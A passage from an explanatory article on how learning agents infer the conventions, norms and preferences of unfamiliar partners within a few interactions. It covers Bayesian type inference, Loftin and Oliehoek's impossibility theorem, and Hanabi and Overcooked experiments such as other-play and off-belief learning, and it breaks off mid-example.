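# Learning the norms, conventions and preferences of unfamiliar agents from a few interactions

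## The problem of meeting an unfamiliar agent

Two drivers who approach each other on an unmarked road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and they crash if they choose differently. Either side works equally well if both drivers choose it. An artificial agent that meets a stranger, whether a program or a person, faces this problem in many forms. It often has only a few games, rounds or observed actions in which to work out what the stranger expects, permits and wants. Machine learning researchers study how agents can do this and how much it helps to train them beforehand with many different partners.

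Give each driver a reward of 1 for a safe pass and 0 for a crash, and the possible outcomes are these, with driver A's reward first:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *strategy*, which technical papers call a policy, is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, given what it has seen. The *partner* is the other agent, whose strategy the learner does not know in advance. In *self-play*, an agent is trained or tested with copies of itself. Suppose a driver trains this way by trial and error. Early on, the copies pick sides roughly at random. Whichever side happens to come up more often scores higher, so training reinforces it until the driver always keeps to that side, say the left. The driver then scores 1 with its copy, the most the game offers. Another developer runs the same program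 from a different random start and gets a driver that keeps right, which also scores 1 with its copy. If these two drivers meet on a road, both score 0.

*Cross-play* means testing an agent with partners that trained separately. If half of all training runs settle on the left side of the road and half on the right, drivers from separate runs match half the time, for an average score of 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the same example with robots that learn to swerve left or right and crash in half their encounters. The split also appears in a more complex setting in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), where ten agents drove around a grid, with a reward of 1 for each goal reached and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups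 settled on the left of the road and others on the right. An agent earned less in a group with the other convention than it had in its own.

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at chess and Go, which are zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum against any opponent, so it does not matter which equilibrium the stranger has learned. When players share a reward, that guarantee no longer holds, and the other player's mistakes hurt the agent instead of helping it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which an agent counts on its partner to take the best branch, aims for a reward of 8,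 and ends up with 1 when the partner errs.

### Conventions, norms and preferences

A *convention* is one of several possible ways to coordinate, each of which works only if everyone involved follows it. The modern account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), which analyses a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this as arguably still the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces the idea back to David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without any agreement. Driving on the right is a convention among Americans, who could just as well all drive on the left, but eating and sleeping are not conventions, because people have no alternative to them.

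Computer scientists use the word somewhat more loosely. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, call any joint strategy of a team a convention, and reserve "equilibrium convention" for the stricter sense. In the stricter sense, to learn a convention is to find out which equilibrium the others are already playing. Lerer and Peysakhovich write this down exactly. Given a set of observed situations *s* and actions *a*, choose the strategies π that maximise

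Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

subject to each player's strategy being a *best response* to the rest, meaning the strategy that earns the most against them. In words: of all the equilibria, take the one that makes the observed actions most probable. For the driving game a single observed pass settles it. In large games nobody can list the equilibria, and the learner needs some approximation.

A *norm* is a group's shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, upheld by *sanctions*, which are visible penalties or signs of disapproval that follow a violation. To learn a norm, an agent must work out which acts are permitted. Sanctions are important evidence because the physical outcome of an act may not show whether it is permitted. For example, a driver who overtakes on the wrong side may avoid a crash, but other drivers may still honk. Norms and conventions overlap in practice. Keeping right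 is a convention that the police also enforce in most places with right-hand traffic.

A *preference* is what an agent wants, represented as a reward function that others cannot see. The function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the learner has to recover it, or enough of it to be useful, from what the partner does. A partner's capabilities determine which actions are feasible, and its preferences explain which of those it picks. A driver who slows at every junction may value safety more than saving time, or may have bad brakes. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) emphasizes this distinction. Someone who always leaves the bulky objects to the household robot may be choosing to, or may be unable to lift them. A few observations will often fit either explanation.

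An agent can also predict a partner's behavior without modeling the reasons for it. It can keep a list of *types*, each a hypothesis about a partner's complete strategy, and identify which type best predicts what the partner does.

### The k-shot protocol

*k-shot adaptation* means improving with a new partner within *k* interactions, where *k* is small. To test for it, experimenters train the agent with a set of partner strategies, called the *population*, and reserve other partners, called *held-out partners*, for testing. At test time the agent gets *k* interactions with one held-out partner. It knows the rules of the game and sees what any player in its position would see, including the partner's visible actions and usually the shared reward. It does not see the partner's strategy, private information or, when the task is to learn preferences, reward function. After the scored game, the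 experimenters erase the agent's memory of that partner and start the next trial.

The most explicit version is in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposes the card game Hanabi as a benchmark. The agent receives records of ten games that a held-out team played among itself, then replaces one member of that team for a single scored game. The paper recommends at least 1,000 such trials per team, drawn from at least 100 different sets of ten games. It also recommends reporting how the held-out teams score when paired with each other, because a pool of partners who all play alike would be an easy test.

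Adaptation is better measured by the gain J(*k*) − J(0), where J(*k*) is the expected reward in the game that follows *k* interactions, than by J(*k*) alone. In some games, a *static generalist* can also score well. This is a strategy that does tolerably with many partners without changing its behaviour to suit any of them. In the driving game, against a population split evenly between left and right, no static strategy averages more than 0.5, while a driver that watches one pass and copies its partner's side gets 1 in the next game.

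Some papers report *regret* instead, which is the reward lost compared with the best strategy in a stated comparison set. For example, a driver might start on the left, meet a partner who always keeps right, and switch after the first crash. The driver would earn 9 over ten encounters. Always keeping right would have earned 10, so the driver's regret is 1.

Experiments differ widely in what *k* counts. It counts whole games for Bard and colleagues, completed tasks for Tisnikar and colleagues, and single observed actions for Lerer and Peysakhovich, for whom 20 actions, two from each of ten drivers, were enough to steer training towards the right side of the road. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) have an agent revise its belief about the partner after each of the partner's actions within a game. A two-player game of Hanabi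 that runs until the deck is empty contains at least 40 plays and discards, not counting hints. Ten such games contain more than 400 actions, so "ten-shot" in one paper can mean twenty times as many actions as "twenty-shot" in another.

Actions differ in how much they reveal, so converting everything to actions would not fix this. One action shows which side of the road a driver uses. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's environments, a speaker names three landmarks with symbols from a set of 20, which allows 6,840 codes. An observer can't be sure of the code until it has seen a symbol for each landmark, and seeing the same landmark named again adds no information.

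It also matters whether the agent learns by watching or by playing. An agent can study records of a team's own games without hurting its score, but those records never show how the partner reacts to a stranger's mistakes. Bard and colleagues mention two harder alternatives, which are to give the agent ten warm-up games or to give it no prior information and average its score over the first ten games. Averaging counts early blunders against the agent, so a learner that explores boldly could rank high after warm-up games but low on the ten-game average.

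### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Ad hoc teamwork is one of two older research programmes related to this one. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set out its challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, which is to cooperate with partners without prior arrangement. They open with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. The strangers who rush to help share a goal, but they do not know who has a phone or first-aid training, and some have no common language.

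They also specified how to compare two candidate agents. An evaluator draws a task and a team whose expected score on it reaches a set minimum, removes one member at random, and records the team's score with each candidate in turn filling the gap. The evaluator repeats this many times and adds up each candidate's scores. The minimum excludes teams that would have failed anyway. The result holds only for that pool of teammates and that range of tasks. The procedure also puts no limit on how long the newcomer may take to adapt, whereas k-shot adaptation adds such a limit to ad hoc teamwork.

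*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with an independently trained partner with no earlier interaction. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with ten identical levers. Two strangers each pull one, and both earn 1 if they pull the same. With no prior arrangement they can only choose at random, for an expected reward of 0.1. They meet once, so there is nothing to learn from; whatever helps must already be in the strategy. (Their own method, other-play, trains agents to avoid conventions that rest on arbitrary labels.)

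Zero-shot coordination differs from the few-interaction problem in the partners it assumes, as well as in setting *k* = 0. Hu and colleagues assume a partner that is also built for zero-shot play. Zand and colleagues point out that agents from separate runs of the same algorithm must therefore coordinate with each other, but need not coordinate with anyone else, including humans. Tisnikar and colleagues add that zero-shot work assumes one known reward function for both players, which ad hoc teamwork need not do, though they find that the two fields now use much the same methods.

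The problem is harder with an *adaptive partner*, one that changes its own strategy in response to the learning agent. Stone and colleagues observed that an agent with a fixed teammate should learn the teammate's strategy and play the best response to it, but that even the simplest repeated game becomes complicated once the teammate learns too. For example, if two drivers start on different sides of the road and each keeps switching to the side the other took last time, they will never settle on the same side.

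*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) records the language model Claude Opus 4.5 reasoning about a repeated game with five levers, where each player sees a different hidden numbering. The model's answer identified the risk that the players would swap levers endlessly. To prevent this, it proposed that each player start with lever 1, then follow the partner if the partner's lever has a higher number in the player's own numbering, and otherwise stay. This fails if the opening levers differ. Each player sees the other's lever as higher than 1, so both follow and they swap. Each then sees the partner on lever 1, which is lower, so both stay and never match.

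### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the experimental work uses two games with shared rewards. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four in games of four or five players. They work together to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

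On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all of a teammate's cards that match. Each hint uses one of the team's eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If a played card does not fit its stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. The team scores one point per card in the stacks, up to 25, or zero if it has lost all its lives. Some researchers instead still count the cards played before the team lost its third life, and Bard and colleagues warn that this makes a considerable difference when strangers play together.

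Players can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify every card they need. Good teams therefore rely on conventions that give hints extra meaning. Bard and colleagues found one trained agent that used colour hints to mark a teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used them to indicate which card to play. They paired eleven trained agents with each other in the two-player game. Each agent scored 20 or more with its own copy, but some scored close to zero with every other partner. None of the eleven used sample games, so the results show how badly fixed conventions clash but not how well an adaptive agent could do.

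Carroll and colleagues simplified the video game Overcooked to two cooks in a small grid kitchen. The cooks place three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, for a shared reward of 20. At each timestep, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with the tile ahead. A game lasts 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means the cooks served ten soups.

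The kitchen's layout determines which kind of coordination matters. Of the five original layouts, Cramped Room mostly tests whether the cooks can keep out of each other's way. Asymmetric Advantages rewards a division of labour that suits each cook's position, and Coordination Ring requires the cooks to agree on a direction of travel. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can save time by passing onions across the counter, a shortcut they must discover together.

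In Overcooked, a cook can see everything except its partner's strategy. Sarkar and colleagues point out that a cook trained in self-play may expect onions from the right and react badly when a person brings them from the left. Raw scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the rules also vary. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) has the cooks make tomato soup, while *NestRL* (2026) uses three or six recipes and includes some partners that can't prepare all of them.

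Evidence on k-shot adaptation includes mathematical limits on what an agent can learn from a few interactions. Some experiments test particular training methods with simulated partners, and others test whether agents can infer preferences and group norms. Trials with people show how much of this carries over to human partners.

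## Theory: what a few interactions can reveal

An agent that keeps a list of possible partner types can calculate how much a few observed actions should change its beliefs about the partner. It starts with a *prior* P(θ), the probability it assigns to type θ before the partner has acted, and updates this to a *posterior* P(θ | H), the probability given the history of play H.

Write π(*aₜ* | *Hₜ*, θ) for the probability that type θ takes action *aₜ* after history *Hₜ*. The probability of the whole history under θ is the product of these terms, times the probabilities of the agent's own moves and of any chance events. The agent's moves and the chance events don't depend on θ once the history is known, so they appear in every type's product and cancel. Bayes' rule then gives

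P(θ | H) = P(θ) ∏ₜ π(*aₜ* | *Hₜ*, θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′) ∏ₜ π(*aₜ* | *Hₜ*, θ′).

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) combines this update with a planner. The planner calculates each action's expected long-run payoff under every type, weights the results by the posterior, and picks the action with the highest total. Zand and colleagues use the same kind of update in Hanabi.

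Suppose a driver thinks a partner is equally likely to be one of two types. Type A goes left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.2. The partner goes left, left, then right.

| Observed so far | Probability under A | Probability under B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| left, left | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| left, left, right | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.72 |

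The single right turn outweighs one left turn as evidence, because a right turn is eight times as likely under B as under A, while a left turn is 4.5 times as likely under A as under B.

### How many observations it takes

Logarithms turn the products into sums. With equal priors, the log of the odds for A against B is the sum, over observations, of ln[π(*a* | A) / π(*a* | B)]. Each left adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and each right subtracts ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. If the partner really is type A, the average gain per observation is

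D = 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 ≈ 1.15.

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence of A from B. A posterior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.94, so the driver needs on average about 2.94 / 1.15 ≈ 2.6 observations, or about three. Type A produces three lefts in a row 73% of the time, which brings the posterior to 99%, but one right among the three leaves it at 72%.

Now give the driver 99 rivals to A instead of one, all equally likely at the start, and let each observation count against every rival as strongly as it counts against B. The odds for A against any single rival must now reach 19 × 99. In general, with *m* rivals,

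*k* ≈ (ln *m* + ln 19) / D.

For 99 rivals this gives 7.54 / 1.15 ≈ 6.6, or about seven observations. A million rivals would take about fifteen. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of types, so adding many hypotheses requires few extra observations but much more computing time.

Similarity between types increases the number of observations needed far more. If B went left with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, D would fall to about 0.037 and the driver would need around 80 observations to tell the two types apart. Often the driver wouldn't need to tell them apart, since the same response suits both. Albrecht and colleagues advise against lists of near-identical types for roughly this reason, since they add computation but lead to much the same plan.

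Their experiments give some idea of the speeds to expect. An agent played 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, using ten types that always included the partner's true one. It often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. (The formula with nine rivals and D = 1.15 gives 4.5, but their types were mostly more complicated than A and B.)

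The prior still affected payoffs long after the agent had identified its partner's type. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the partner adapted to those moves, so the rest of the game played out differently. The agent fairly consistently earned more with a prior that favoured the types it could earn most from than with a uniform prior, even though the favourable prior was unrelated to the partner's actual type.

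*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves a long-run counterpart to these calculations. If players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, Bayesian updating eventually makes their predictions of future play accurate. It is enough that each player gives the other's true strategy some positive probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition a "grain of truth", according to the survey article *Belief Learning*. The theorem doesn't limit how many interactions this learning takes, and it guarantees accurate predictions only along the path that play actually takes. A player's predictions of how the other would respond to a move nobody makes can stay badly wrong forever.

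### Types that behave alike until probed

In the driving example, the partner's turns are informative whatever the observer does, but many differences between strategies show only in response to particular moves. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two actions, C and D, and two types of partner, tolerant and touchy. Both types play C as long as the agent does. If the agent plays D, the tolerant type switches to D permanently with probability 0.1, and the touchy type with probability 0.5. While the agent keeps playing C, every observation is equally likely under both types, so the quantity D in the formula above is zero and the agent can't learn which type it faces, even after a thousand rounds.

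Playing D once yields information but can permanently end the partner's cooperation. With equal priors, this happens with probability 0.3, and the posterior for the touchy type then rises to 0.83. It stays there because both types now behave identically again.

Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on how many encounters remain. For example, a driver who has always waited at a one-lane bridge doesn't know whether the other driver would give way. Waiting scores 0. Going first gains 1 if the other driver gives way and loses 4 if not. With even odds and *n* encounters left, a driver who goes first once and then acts on the result expects to gain 0.5*n* − 2, so the probe is worthwhile only when more than four encounters remain. A driver who plans only one encounter ahead expects to lose 1.5 by going first, and so never tries it.

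Albrecht and colleagues' planner needs no separate rule for exploration, because it predicts how each of its own actions would change its later beliefs. This works if the other agent's true type is on the planner's list of candidates and the planner looks far enough ahead. The computation required grows exponentially with the planning depth, and in their experiments, looking further ahead but still not far enough sometimes increased the effect of a bad prior.

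### A true strategy missing from the list

A posterior gives the probability of each type relative to the others on the list, so a type can have a high posterior even if it describes the partner poorly. Suppose the partner really goes left with probability 0.7, while the driver still considers only A (0.9) and B (0.2). A typical run of seven observations has five lefts and two rights, which gives A a posterior of 0.97. The driver is then almost certain that the partner is type A and expects it to go right 10% of the time, when it actually does so 30% of the time.

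Sometimes a wrong type does no harm. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner alternates left, right, left, right, and the task ends once the agent and partner make the same choice. The agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", both of which mispredict half the partner's moves. The agent still succeeds by the second move, when both types correctly predict right. If the list instead contains only "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the wrong side every time and expects to succeed on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list *critical*, because it can trap the agent in a loop that its hypotheses give it no reason to leave.

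They also prove that wrong types are good enough for a task if an agent using them passes through equivalent situations, with the same probabilities, as an agent that knows the partner's true behaviour. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht, 2019) proposes that experts check this in advance with standard model-checking software. The check requires a description of the partner's true behaviour, which an agent meeting a stranger lacks.

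Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test that an agent can use during play. The agent simulates the actions a hypothesised type would have taken at each point in the actual history. It then scores the real and simulated actions by how well they fit the type, and rejects the type if the scores differ too much. An agent that rejects all its types can fall back on a cautious strategy or start learning a new model from scratch.

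Such a test has little power with few observations. In the seven-observation run above, type A would produce two or more rights about 15% of the time, so a simple test at the usual 5% level would not reject type A. The driver is 97% confident in the wrong type well before it has enough evidence to detect the mistake.

### A partner that changes

The product formula assumes that the partner's type is fixed. If a partner switches at random between a type that always goes left and one that always goes right, it will soon have made both moves. Each type gives one of those moves probability zero, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined.

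Albrecht and colleagues study a fix that adds the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. In this example, the sum gives the correct shares, half and half. But when the partner does not change, adding leaves the driver less certain of the partner's type. In the driving example with a partner who is always type A, the sum grows on average by 0.82 per observation for A and by 0.26 for B, so the belief in A levels off near 76% and never reaches 95%, however long the driver watches. The sum is guaranteed to give the correct shares only if the types become nearly deterministic and stop predicting the same actions.

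A type takes the whole history as input, so it can include a rule for learning. A partner that adapts is then also a fixed type, though a complicated one. It is hard to include the right learning rule in the list of types, especially when both players reason this way.

Two drivers might each assume that the other goes left with some fixed probability, estimate that probability from past encounters, and pick the side the other seems to favour. Each driver's choice then depends on the history, so neither goes left with a fixed probability. Each driver's actual strategy is therefore not among the strategies the other considers possible.

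Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem is general. In many infinitely repeated games, if players optimise against beliefs that are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. He extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Adding strategies with longer memories to the list does not help. *Belief Learning* gives the example of two players who each believe that the other remembers the last *k* rounds. The best response to that belief requires a memory of more than *k* rounds, so whatever *k* is, each player uses a strategy that is not on the other's list.

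This weakens the case for Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but their proof still holds. Two players can satisfy the condition if their beliefs already fit each other's strategies to some degree, but then part of the coordination problem was solved before they met. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy on the list. He finds that under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games. This is encouraging for cases like the drivers and cooks, but the result assumes that both players reason this way and have unlimited time.

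### The impossibility theorem

An agent might try out its options and keep whichever yields the highest payoff, without using hypotheses. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, ask whether any learning algorithm can do this reliably with a partner that also adapts. Their learner knows the game's payoffs, sees every action, and plays forever, so the only unknown is the partner's strategy.

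They measure success by *adaptive regret*:

R = max over *e* in E of V(*e*, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here φ is the partner's strategy, π is the learner's, and V is the learner's long-run average payoff. E is a finite comparison set of simple strategies, such as "always choose action 1". The first term is what the learner would have earned by following the best strategy in E from the start, with the partner reacting to that strategy. External regret, which is more common, compares fixed actions against the moves the partner actually made, as if the partner would have made the same moves whatever the learner did.

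Trigger strategies show at once why there is a problem. The learner chooses a row and the partner a column, and the entries are the learner's payoffs:

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ***a*₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays *b*₁ until the learner plays *a*₂, then switches to *b*₃ forever. Another plays *b*₂ until the learner plays *a*₁, then also switches to *b*₃ forever. A learner that knew which partner it had would earn 2 per round. Without that knowledge, it risks causing the permanent switch on its first move, since each action does so with one of the two partners. Its best option is to choose that move by tossing a coin, which earns 1.5 per round on average, a regret of 0.5.

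Few people would call a partner like that cooperative, so Loftin and Oliehoek exclude it. They require the partner to be *open-ended*, meaning that if the learner commits permanently to a member *e* of the comparison set, its average payoff will eventually approach a fixed value μₑ, whatever happened before. The learner can therefore recover from any mistake, but recovery may take arbitrarily long.

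Their main theorem states that, for any number of actions N ≥ 3, there is a game with N actions per player in which every learning algorithm fails against some open-ended partner, with

R ≥ ½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. For N = 3 the bound is about 0.06, for N = 10 about 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

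The proof uses a repeated version of Hu and colleagues' lever game, with N levers. Suppose first that N = 10 and the learner eventually settles on one lever. The partner pulls levers at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, it will match the learner on only the lever the learner was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. A learner that settled on another lever matches one time in ten forever, though always pulling the special lever would have earned 1. Averaged over where the learner might settle, its payoff is at most about 0.2, so its regret is at least about 0.8.

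A learner that never stops switching levers does badly for a different reason. The partner knows the learner's algorithm and can calculate how long it will probably stay with its current lever. The partner pulls levers at random for that long and would match the learner from then on, but by then the learner has almost always switched. The learner averages about 0.1 per round, whereas it would have averaged 1 in the long run by sticking with any one lever.

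A learner might also randomize whether it ever settles. Let γ be the probability that it never settles against a random partner. The two constructions then force regrets of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ and γ[(N − 1)/N − δ], and the hostile partner uses whichever is larger. The learner's best γ makes the two equal, which gives the bound in the theorem.

The learner fails, even though the game goes on forever and data is unlimited, because the partner keeps moving the point at which the evidence would become informative. Such a partner has to be designed against one particular algorithm, and ordinary partners have neither the knowledge nor the motive for that. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee but gives little indication of how often an algorithm will fail with the partners it is likely to meet.

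Several changes to the assumptions would escape it:

- **A fixed trial period.** If some fixed number of rounds is always enough to judge an option, whatever came before, known algorithms achieve zero adaptive regret. This is a strong requirement. *Fictitious play*, a standard learning rule that responds to the frequencies of all past actions, violates it. After a thousand rounds of one action from the learner, such a partner needs about another thousand of the new one before it switches.
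- **A partner that adapts for a reason.** Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner chooses the simplest strategy that is a best response to its beliefs about the learner, or that it reasons only a limited number of levels deep. They leave an algorithm with guarantees under either assumption to future work.
- **Limits on computation.** Against a learner that may or may not settle, the hostile partner's calculation might never finish. Whether some computable algorithm succeeds against all computable open-ended partners is an open question.

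Defining regret so that it forgives the learner's early mistakes does not help. The same kind of bound provably holds when regret compares the learner only with what it could still have earned after the worst possible start.

### Learning from a population's own games

A newcomer can often learn about a stranger by watching how the stranger's community behaves, as well as by playing with the stranger. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) analyzes how much of this observation the newcomer needs. Two players meet for T rounds of a game with N actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player has a private preference, called its type, which here means a reward function rather than a complete strategy. The newcomer first receives records of games between members of the population. These records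 include both players' preferences, which would be hard to obtain for people.

They consider two properties that a population may have. An agent is *consistent* if, against any partner, its average external regret over the T rounds is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This means it does almost as well as the best single action would have done against the moves its partner actually made. Two agents are *compatible* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, each earns within ε of what it would get in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium, one that no other equilibrium beats for both players at once.

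Neither consistency nor compatibility implies the other. Suppose two players each get a payoff of 2 if they match on one action and 1 if they match on another. Two consistent agents can get stuck on the worse match, since neither gains by switching alone, while two compatible agents would find the better one. Compatibility does not require the best conceivable outcome, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard is mutual defection because it is the only equilibrium.

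The newcomer aims for low *altruistic regret*, which is how much less its partner gets than in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for that partner. How much data the newcomer needs depends on which properties hold.

**Consistency alone.** In some populations, no amount of data is enough to learn good cooperation. The members may all have learned behavior that leads to poor outcomes, in which case the records contain no good cooperation to copy. The members also have no reason to signal their preferences to a newcomer.

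**Compatibility alone.** Members may use a secret handshake. Each spends the first *k* rounds on a sequence of moves that reveals its preference, and then both play the equilibrium agreed for that pair of preferences. If either one makes a wrong move, the other may punish it forever. There are N^(2*k*) possible joint openings. If the records contain M different ones, and a newcomer facing an unfamiliar opening can only guess, it fails with probability

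(1 − 1/N^*k*)(1 − M/N^(2*k*)).

To keep this below δ, the newcomer needs M ≥ N^(2*k*) − δN^(3*k*)/(N^*k* − 1). (The printed theorem has N − 1 in the denominator, but its derivation gives N^*k* − 1.) With three actions, a three-round handshake and δ = 0.05, the newcomer must have seen 692 of the 729 possible openings. With a five-round handshake, it must have seen about 56,000 of 59,049.

**Both properties.** The same failure probability applies to some populations of this kind, so a newcomer with no data still has no guarantee. But it can stop copying once cooperation is under way, because a consistent partner responds sensibly to whatever the newcomer does. In this approach, which Loftin and colleagues call *imitate-then-commit*, the newcomer copies the recorded behaviour for the first T̃ rounds. It then uses the frequency of each pair of actions in those rounds to compute a strategy to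 which the partner's best response gives the partner an average payoff at least as high as before. It plays that strategy for the remaining rounds.

Their upper bound on the expected altruistic regret is

2δ + δ(K) + (2(T − T̃)/T + 1)ε, where δ(K) = min{T̃, N^(2(T̃+1)) |Θ| T̃² log K / K}.

The right-hand side does not grow with the length of the game, so it makes sense as an average per round.

| Symbol | Meaning |
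|---|---|
| K | number of recorded games |
| N | number of actions per player |
| \|Θ\| | number of possible preferences |
| T | rounds in a game |
| T̃ | rounds the newcomer spends imitating |
| ε | tolerance in the definitions of consistency and compatibility |
| δ | probability that either property fails in a given game |
| δ(K) | error from imperfect imitation, which shrinks as K grows |

The bound improves on plain imitation because its exponent contains T̃ instead of T. With two actions, two possible preferences and a target of 0.1 for δ(K), the formula gives about 600,000 recorded games for imitating three rounds and more than 10¹⁸ for imitating a whole 20-round game. These amounts are guaranteed to be enough, but a better method might need far fewer. The bound also assumes that members of the population reach good cooperation with each other within the first T̃ rounds, so it is of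 little use for communities whose members take a long time to do so.

All of these records come from other pairs. The newcomer plays only the T̃ rounds of imitation with its new partner before it commits.

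## Hanabi experiments: avoiding arbitrary conventions or identifying the partner's

Researchers have tried two ways to make Hanabi agents play well with strangers. One is to train agents that avoid arbitrary conventions, so that agents from separate training runs understand each other from the first move. The other is to give an agent a library of strategies and have it work out during play which one its partner is using.

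### Other-play

The other-play method of Hu and colleagues changes self-play so that arbitrary choices no longer pay off. It requires a list of the game's *symmetries*, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colour names is a symmetry, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 of them. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of player 1's strategy with player 2's. Other-play maximises

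E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

the average score when a randomly drawn symmetry φ relabels the partner's strategy.

Suppose one of the ten levers in the lever game pays 0.9 instead of 1. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, but which one varies between runs. Under other-play, the relabelling scrambles those nine levers for the partner, so pulling any one of them produces a match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its payoff, so no relabelling moves it. Other-play agents therefore learn to pull it, and they earn 0.9 with other-play agents from different runs as well as with their own copies.

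Training in Hanabi has three steps:

1. At the start of each game, the program draws a random colour permutation for each player.
2. Each player sees and acts in its own colours, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other.
3. The program updates the strategy from the shared score, as in ordinary self-play.

A convention such as "a red hint means discard your first card" stops working because the partner may receive the hint as blue. Conventions that use ranks still work, since swapping 1s and 5s would change the game.

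Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents per method and had every pair play 10,000 games. Their base method scored 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training the agents to predict whether each card was playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Much of the improvement came from this prediction task, which encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

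Some arbitrary conventions remained under other-play. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", though another agent could just as well choose the fourth. Other-play doesn't discourage this convention because reshuffling the colours leaves it intact. The method also requires someone to supply the symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard.

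Cui and colleagues trained a hierarchy of agents in which each level learns to respond to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried similar hierarchies and got poor cross-play scores, but Cui and colleagues got competitive ones by training all the levels at the same time.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, try to avoid arbitrary conventions without using symmetries. Their agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed base strategy had chosen them, but when planning, it assumes that both players will act sensibly from now on. The simplest base strategy picks actions at random. If a random player says that a card is green, the card is green, but the choice of hint reveals nothing else. An agent that reads hints this way plays a *grounded* strategy.

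They illustrate this with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can end the game for a reward of 1, switch on a light without penalty, or take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Bob then either names the pet, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or opts out for 0.5.

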